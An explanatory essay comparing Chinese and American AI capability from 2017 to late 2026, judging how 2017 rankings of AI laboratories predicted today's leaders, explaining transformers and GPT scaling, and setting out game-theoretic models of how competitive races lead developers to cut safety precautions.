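Ding built an index from four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and commercial activity. For each driver, he chose quantities he could count and calculated each country's share of the world total. A country with all the world's AI capability would score 100.

| Driver | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
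| | Funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–16 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

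He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four results:

China: (5.8 + 20.0 + 16.8 + 25.9) ÷ 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) ÷ 4 = 33

China was ahead only in data. Qi Lu, Baidu's chief operating officer, thought data mattered most and would outweigh the country's weaknesses elsewhere. The two countries would score equally if data counted about 5.2 times as much as each of the other drivers (solving 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6 for the weight *w*; Ding says "over four times"). Few people in 2018 would have given data that much weight, especially after AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without any human games.

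The data score is also the weakest part of the index. Ding could not find comparable figures for data itself, so he used the number of phone users instead. Google and Facebook collected data from users worldwide, but under this measure that data counts towards the countries where those users lived.

China's commercial score depends heavily on one exceptional year. China received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, but only 11.3% in 2016. Using the 2016 figure lowers its total from 17 to 14. A different estimate of past investment, which Ding mentions but does not use, would raise it to 19. All three totals are well below the American score of about 33.

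Ding measured countries' potential in all kinds of AI. For AGI, chips and research probably mattered more than phone users and start-up funding. China averages 11 on chips and research and the United States 42, so the American lead in what AGI seemed to need was closer to four to one than two to one.

### Near parity or a long lead?

People who thought China had nearly caught up could point to its research output. The Obama White House noted that China had passed the United States in the number of articles on deep learning in 2014. China's State Council claimed only second place in 2017, but that was for scientific papers and patents more generally. China's share of presentations at the AAAI conference rose from 12.1% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2015, while the American share fell from 55.2% to 48.4%.

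McKinsey found that American and British research had more influence than Chinese research by the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. This measure favours countries that started early. Dai reported in *China's AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric* that China later improved on citations too, but that measure was based on the most-cited half of all papers, which is not a very selective group.

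Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's executive chairman, gave the best-known warning at a conference in Washington on 1 November 2017. He said China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. These dates were the State Council's own targets, which Schmidt treated as a forecast. He wanted the American government to write its own strategy and welcome more foreign researchers.

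When asked to compare China with the United States, Yann LeCun stressed that the most advanced laboratories, such as Google Brain, OpenAI and his own at Facebook, were American. Nearly half of American researchers had worked in the field for more than ten years, compared with a quarter of those in China.

Part of the disagreement was over what counted as leading. China was strong in uses of AI such as speech and face recognition, while the United States was strong in new methods and the chips to run them. Ding later questioned even China's advantage in uses of AI, arguing in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that the most important factor is how widely a country's businesses adopt a technology, and that China was behind in this because of regulation and a shortage of skilled people.

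### Chip controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls targeted hardware, the driver on which China had scored lowest in Ding's index. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, the Chinese government responded by making self-sufficiency in chips a priority, with the telecoms company Huawei leading the work.

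In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that DeepSeek claimed to have spent just $6m on training, and that Nvidia lost almost $600bn of its market value in a day. The $6m covered only the final training run of the model on which R1 was built, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips.

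The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names four leading Chinese developers: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba. Only Alibaba belonged to the national team of 2017, and the other three did not yet exist. This shows how little the plan determined which companies would build China's most general systems. The science ministry's selection was not exactly a failed prediction, though, because it had chosen the team for tasks such as self-driving cars.

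### How far behind are Chinese models now?

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Axios responded with an article headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

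British and American government testers, who examined the model's hacking ability, were less impressed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used tests that included turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis index.

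Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones usually compare the dates on which each reached the same level. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's average gap because American companies often keep their best models private for months. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models.

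| Estimate from | Models covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, open or closed, since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models from any country, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| US government testers, reported by Axios | DeepSeek's newest model in April 2026 | about 8 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, late 2026 | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese models against American ones, including unreleased ones | about 9 |

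The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, have mostly been Chinese in 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire judged that Kimi K3 was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere. If he is right, Epoch's two averages are compatible, and Chinese models were closer to four months behind than seven for much of 2026.

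Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of test scores, which makes it look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of test, because scores can't differ much when all the best models are close to the maximum. On the government hacking tests, Kimi K3's score was 58% below the American average.

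American companies lead Chinese ones by only six or seven months, despite having far more computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should put them 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover about half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. That leaves 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes, though the evidence on distillation is scarce. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that it explains their progress.

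Release timing may also make Chinese companies look closer to the frontier than they are. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months.

The gap appeared to be widening again by late November. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of that difference comes from recent changes to the index. But the US Commerce Department had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed new models as a result. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months. Huawei's next AI chip will perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision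 operations a second, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

Many Americans still talk as if China were about to overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian blames this on anxiety and a habit of treating China's ambitions as achievements. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger American lead how big it would have to be before the United States could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

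## How well did the 2017 rankings predict the leaders?

The 2017 rankings correctly predicted that Google would stay near the front, but they generally underrated OpenAI. None could include Anthropic, which has the highest-scoring model in late November 2026, because it was not founded until 2021.

That is a verdict on who leads today, but Bostrom picked DeepMind as the one that would reach AGI first. He could still turn out to be right. Nobody can settle that question yet, because people disagree even about how close existing systems are to AGI. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. But when Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra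 at real work?*).

Jang and The Economist were describing 2017 and made no claim about 2026, so judging their rankings as forecasts is a little unfair. However, Musk and others used such comparisons to decide what to do next.

### Who leads in November 2026

The top four models on 17 November were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (65), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (62), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59), according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Fable leads only at its maximum setting. One step lower, it ties with Astra at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

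The order of the leading models changes fast. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Opus 5.5 first with a score of 58 and Google's best model sixth with 50. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place, according to iXBT's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), and lost it to Fable 5.2 on 9 November. At the start of November, Google was therefore first, where Bostrom and Jang had put it in 2017.

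Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also top Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch finds that no model since has led for much more than three months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days in 2025.

Revenue is harder to compare because there are no audited figures for OpenAI, which is still private, or for Google DeepMind, whose revenue Alphabet does not report separately. Anthropic's revenue was $41m in 2023, $4.59bn in 2025 and $33.24bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) and *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Investors valued the company at about $2tn when its shares began trading on 19 November.

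### The 2017 order, firm by firm

| Firm | Jang's place in 2017 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1 | Part of Google DeepMind, which has the third-ranked model |
| Google | 2= | As above |
| OpenAI | 2= | Second-ranked model |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2= | Had no model above 50 on 27 October |
| Baidu | 3= | Not among the four leading Chinese developers |
| Microsoft | 3= | Invests in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells their models |
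| Apple | 4 | Licenses Google's Gemini models for Siri |
| IBM | 10 | No frontier model |
| Anthropic | Did not exist | First-ranked model |
| xAI | Did not exist | Had no model above 50 on 27 October |

Jang did well. Three of his top four are among today's leaders, although two of those three have since merged. Facebook was his main miss. It had plenty of money, one of the best-regarded laboratories and, by Sutskever's estimate, more GPUs than anyone except Google. But LeCun doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and the company, now Meta, has never held a clear lead in them. It now competes mainly on price. Artificial Analysis finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are the only companies with models that no rival can match at the same cost per task.

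Microsoft and Amazon have done better as suppliers than as developers. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that the cloud marketplaces of Microsoft, Amazon and Google brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue, and that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110bn on Amazon's cloud. The large companies in The Economist's ranking are earning a good deal from AI even when another company builds the best model.

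Musk founded xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. It bought huge numbers of chips to catch up with OpenAI and came close to the leaders in mid-2025, but has since fallen back. xAI is now part of SpaceX. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff, will use computing power that Musk assembled, and may eventually pay as much as $3bn a month under an agreement involving SpaceX's AI business.

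### What a transformer computes

On 12 June 2017, eight researchers at Google posted *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. They hoped to improve on translation programs that used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many chips are available.

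A transformer drops the running summary and lets every word draw directly on every other. It represents each word (or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. From that list it computes three more: a query, which stands for what the word is looking for, a key, which stands for what it has to offer, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Training determines how the network computes all three. The central formula is:

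Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key and gives each pair of words a score. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of each key, stops the scores from growing too large for the network to learn well. The softmax function turns a word's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The result for each word is the weighted average of all the values.

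In "The pianist dropped the cup because she", the word "she" might score 2 with "pianist", 1 with "dropped" and 0 with "cup" after the division. This example leaves out the other words. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new list of numbers for "she" comes mostly from "pianist", so later layers can treat the two words as referring to the same person. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys, so it can follow several kinds of relationship at once.

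None of these comparisons depends on another, so a GPU or TPU can do them all at once as a few large multiplications. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so 1,000 words make a million pairs. Researchers accepted this drawback because training became so much faster. The larger of the paper's two translation models translated English to German better than all earlier systems after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs, far fewer than the 600 OpenAI had.

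### From the transformer to ChatGPT

On the evening that Google's paper appeared, Sutskever sent Musk his first fortnightly update, which OpenAI later published. He described self-play as "magical" and as a key path to AGI. Nothing in the update suggests that OpenAI was about to focus on text. The only language research he listed was an experiment in which simulated agents invented their own language.

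The bet grew out of a smaller project. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that it had learned to tell praise from complaint without anyone labelling the reviews. The transformer let him try the same idea with longer passages and larger networks. The GPT models (for "generative pre-trained transformer") learn by predicting the next word or word piece in ordinary text. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

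loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of words in the passage, and *p* is the probability the network gave each actual word based only on the words before it. The correct answer for each prediction is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. During training, a transformer can make all the predictions for a passage at once, as long as the programmers block each prediction from using later words.

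| Model | Date | Weights | Training text | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books | One network that needed only slight retraining for each task |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Several paragraphs of coherent prose |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | About 300 billion words and word pieces | New tasks learned from a few examples in the user's request |

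GPT-1 needed only eight GPUs for a month. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many weights and needed a supercomputer. OpenAI paid for it because of a regular pattern that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in January 2020. When data and training time were not the limit, the loss fell in proportion to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of weights. Making a network ten times larger therefore lowered the loss by a modest but predictable amount, about 16%.

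That same month, *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020) reported that few researchers outside OpenAI believed size would be enough. Gary Marcus told Kahn there was no evidence that larger networks would suddenly acquire common sense. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked whether OpenAI had "never heard of the law of diminishing returns". The scaling results do show diminishing returns, since each further 16% improvement requires ten times as many weights. But the critics were wrong to assume that the returns would run out before the models became useful.

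OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a later version of GPT-3, trained further on people's ratings of its answers, which made it much better at doing what users asked. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had developed that kind of training together and had also published their paper on 12 June 2017. Both of ChatGPT's main ingredients were public on the day of Sutskever's update, but he didn't mention either of them in it.

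### Microsoft's billion dollars

Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after GPT-2. That would have covered DeepMind's administrative expenses for about 16 months at the 2018 rate of $746m a year. According to Kahn, OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, so some of the money went straight back to Microsoft. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but the non-profit kept the rights to AGI itself.

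Kahn read the deal as a quiet admission that Microsoft's own research was falling short. AlphaGo had made Google look like the leader in all kinds of AI, which helped it recruit researchers and perhaps sell cloud services. One start-up founder told Kahn that buying DeepMind was "the best marketing spend Google ever made". Because of DeepMind's reputation in 2017, Microsoft decided that it needed a similar laboratory, and so it helped to fund DeepMind's main competitor.

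### The founding of Anthropic and the Google merger

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI during the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. They have said they wanted to put more effort into safety as models grew. They took much of OpenAI's experience of training large models with them. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, and both Google and Amazon invested in the company that year.

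Google still had two laboratories with overlapping aims, Brain and DeepMind. By 2022 each had trained very large language models with its own team and its own share of Google's chips. DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Google merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist. The merged laboratory's first major product, Gemini, came out that December.

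The merger ended the question of whether to count Google and DeepMind together. It also suggests that their combined totals in 2017 overstated Google's strength, because two laboratories that did not share chips or staff could not use all of them on one model.

### How each 2017 measure did

No measure could have pointed to Anthropic, so the table scores each one on Google and OpenAI only.

| Measure in 2017 | Who came out ahead | Pointed to Google? | Pointed to OpenAI? |
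|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Google and DeepMind combined | Yes | No |
| Computing power | Google Brain, then Facebook | Yes | No |
| Money | Google and the other giants | Yes | No |
| Number of staff | DeepMind and the giants | Yes | No |
| Quality of staff, in Jang's opinion | DeepMind and OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations | DeepMind, then OpenAI | Yes | Partly |
| Patents | IBM and Microsoft | No | No |

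Google was so big that it came near the top of almost any list, so naming it took little foresight. Picking out OpenAI, a non-profit with 55 staff, was harder. It did not stand out on the measures based on things anyone could count, and the two that relied on judgement did better. This partly vindicates Brockman's confidence in OpenAI's team.

The 2017 demonstrations pointed to the right laboratories, but partly for the wrong reason. AlphaZero and the Dota program learned from self-play, while GPT learned from human writing. Reinforcement learning became important again in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so DeepMind's 2017 results were a better guide to progress in 2025 than in 2020. Reasoning models are trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and they work through many steps before replying. Epoch AI finds that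 the best scores on its index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without this ability.

### Compute, direction, people or publication?

Sutskever and Karpathy argued in 2017 and 2018 that computing power would decide the outcome. They were right that a developer could not stay ahead without it. Anthropic spent $8.9bn on computing in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost in total. But if computing power had been enough, Google would have led throughout and Facebook would have come second. A laboratory's ability to get funding for more chips later mattered more than the chips it owned in 2017.

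Choice of direction explains more of the difference between OpenAI and Facebook. Google had every ingredient of GPT-3, and in 2018 it built its own transformer, BERT, which it used to improve search. OpenAI concentrated its much smaller resources on making one kind of model bigger. In 2017, though, OpenAI had been just as committed to self-play and robots. It did well because it changed its plans, so nobody could have predicted its success from the ones it stated that year.

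Researchers moved between companies, taking their knowledge with them, too quickly for any ranking to reflect. Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2016. The transformer paper's eight authors had all left Google by 2023, and one of them, Łukasz Kaiser, went to OpenAI. The 2017 totals counted several of Anthropic's founders as employees of OpenAI or Google. These moves help explain how Anthropic, founded in 2021, could catch up so quickly, but not why so many other start-ups with former Google researchers didn't.

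Open publication has the same limitation. Google's paper let OpenAI build GPT without inventing the transformer, and Google's 2019 patent on the design did not stop anyone from using it. But Apple, IBM and every university could read the paper too, so publication explains how Google lost its advantage but not who benefited. OpenAI shared less of its own work. It held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, never released GPT-3's weights, and did not even disclose GPT-4's size.

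The most likely explanation combines all four. Publication and job moves spread Google's methods, OpenAI chose to scale up the right one before others did, and wealthy backers then paid for the computing power. But it is easy to fit an explanation to only three leaders, and these three are not independent, since OpenAI's chief scientist came from Google and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

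Chance also affected which companies came to lead. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned to OpenAI within days. If he had not, Microsoft might now be among the leaders, and Jang's ranking of it below OpenAI would look like a mistake.

Even Jang's good result could easily have been luck. If Google and DeepMind count as one, he ranked seven companies, and his top three included Google and OpenAI, the two of them that lead today. A random pick of three from the seven would include both one time in seven.

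## Why would a race make developers less careful?

A developer that skips safety work gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but shares the extra danger with everyone else. If its rivals reason the same way, they can all end up taking risks that none of them would take alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this argument into a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Future of Humanity Institute report that was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models build on it. In the 2013 model, a race can be perfectly safe or almost certain to end in disaster, depending on how many teams compete, how much they mind losing, how much skill matters, and what they know about each other.

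### The rules of the model

In the model, *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

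Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.5. A weaker team with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.6. The weaker team then builds the first AI, with a 40% chance of disaster instead of 10%.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

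Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Recklessness rarely changes who wins when μ is 10, but it nearly always can when μ is 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, at which no team gains by changing its own safety level alone. They suggested that teams might reach it gradually, as each cut its precautions a little in response to the others.

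### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which methods would lead to it.

All the teams are then in the same position, so at equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team gains *e* from having built it. The benefit of cutting safety is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/*n*. At equilibrium the two are equal:

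*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least *en*. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams are completely safe, three run a 33% risk and five run a 60% risk. Extra rivals don't change how much a team gains by cutting corners, but they make it less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own recklessness.

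### Why information can raise the risk

If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', the equilibrium is:

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

A weak team takes fewer precautions because it needs the extra speed to have a chance, and because it probably won't win, so its carelessness is unlikely to cause a disaster. Strong teams never make up for this by taking more care than they would if they didn't know their own capability, because *en* − *e* + 1 is at least as large as *en* whenever *e* is 1 or less. This is true even of a team with the highest possible capability, μ.

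With two teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. In general, the risk is 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can afford a safety level of:

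*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

At *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.3. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) when μ is at least *e*. (When μ is smaller, the last term disappears.)

These are the risks of disaster for μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
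|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but public information is sometimes safer than private. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

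The teams themselves lose from the extra danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model in terms of each team's expected gain. For two teams at enmity *e* = 1, this is half the probability that the race ends safely, or 0.5 with no information and 0.29 with public information. A windfall clause, a promise by developers to share exceptionally large profits, would make losing less bad, which in the model means a lower *e*. Halving *e* in a five-team race cuts the risk from 60% to 20% with no information, but only from 67% to 45% with public information.

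### When more teams make the race safer

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, or when everyone's capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3% if capabilities are private, but raises it from about 10% to 22% if they are public.

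When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With two teams, each cuts precautions if its capability is below 1.5, and both fall below that 9% of the time. With five teams, the cut-off rises to 3, but all five fall below it only 8% of the time, and the best of them is then usually close to the cut-off and therefore fairly careful. When capabilities are public, the risk depends on whether the top two teams are close, which is more likely with more teams.

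This is a weak argument for breaking up large laboratories. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, and nobody knows the value of μ for AI. Armstrong and colleagues added that the divided teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's abilities.

### What this implies for league tables

The 2017 rankings gave teams more information about their rivals' capabilities, which moved the competition from private towards public information. In the example with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, a perfectly accurate ranking would raise the risk from 33% to 42% with two teams, but by less than a percentage point with five.

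Those tables also mostly showed Google well ahead, and publicizing a wide gap is safe. A leader who is ahead by more than *e* takes full precautions, because nobody is close enough to be a threat. A ranking is dangerous when it shows the leaders almost level. That fits 2017 less well than November 2026, when the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index.

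The model also leaves out teams that respond to bad news by trying to grow. It treats capability as fixed, so a team that learns it is behind can only give up or take more risk. When Musk saw how many papers Google had submitted, he demanded a major expansion of OpenAI or of AI research at Tesla. A league table could therefore intensify a race by leading people to invest more, even if it did not change anyone's precautions at the time.

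Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. With two states whose scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65% chance at *m* = 6 and over 99% at *m* = 60. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

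When *m* is lower, cutting corners is less likely to decide the race and so is less tempting, which generally reduces the risk. Ignorance remains at least as safe as private information, but public information is more dangerous than private only when *m* is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information becomes the safer of the two when *m* falls below 6, because the benefit of letting distant rivals discover that they can relax then outweighs the harm of showing close rivals how close they are.

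They illustrated this with the Soviet Union's claims about its missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States built its own quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The mistaken belief may well have started this build-up, but it cannot explain most of it, since the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 in the four years after it learned the truth.

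AI in 2017 probably had a low *m*, because it was not yet clear which approach would succeed. If so, the rankings of that year were less dangerous than the 2013 model implies. Confidence about what works may raise *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on the project. The discovery that language models improve predictably with size may have raised *m* for AI in a similar way, although nobody has measured *m* for either technology.

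### Who enters, and what precautions cost

Armstrong's 2013 model also assumes a fixed number of teams, whereas real organisations decide whether to compete. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Only the strongest teams find it worth entering, so there are unlikely to be many. In Armstrong's model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk.

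An intermediate prize, meaning a reward for something short of AGI, makes it more likely that someone will find AGI, and Naudé and Dimitri concluded that it also makes public control more urgent. Chatbots have since provided a very large intermediate prize. Naudé and Dimitri recommended that governments tax AI, to reduce the winner's gains, and use their own purchasing to encourage developers to cooperate.

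Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each unit of safety takes one unit off a developer's score, but some safety work also makes a system more useful. For example, the training on people's ratings that made ChatGPT so much more useful than GPT-3 came partly from safety research. A developer would do that kind of work even in a fierce race, so the model exaggerates how much safety work a race would make developers cut. The model applies best to precautions that only cause delay, such as waiting for more tests before a release.

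Safety research can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. As an invented example, suppose both are using an old version with a 5% chance of disaster because a more powerful version has a 40% chance. If researchers reduce that 40% to 15%, both states may decide that the powerful version is now worth using. Their risk would then rise from 5% to 15% even though the research succeeded. Economists call this risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the benefit of making a technology safer.

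Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the 2013 model about close races. In that model, a tie is the most dangerous case when capabilities are public. They found that a capable state somewhat behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe version, then behave more cautiously once it catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it holds back, and the danger comes when it draws level. In both models, greater enmity makes recklessness more attractive.

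In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality a developer that finishes second has also trained and tested dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, and found that both states then take less care. Each state's caution partly protects its rival's success, so each has less reason to be careful.

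### When everyone being careless is not inevitable

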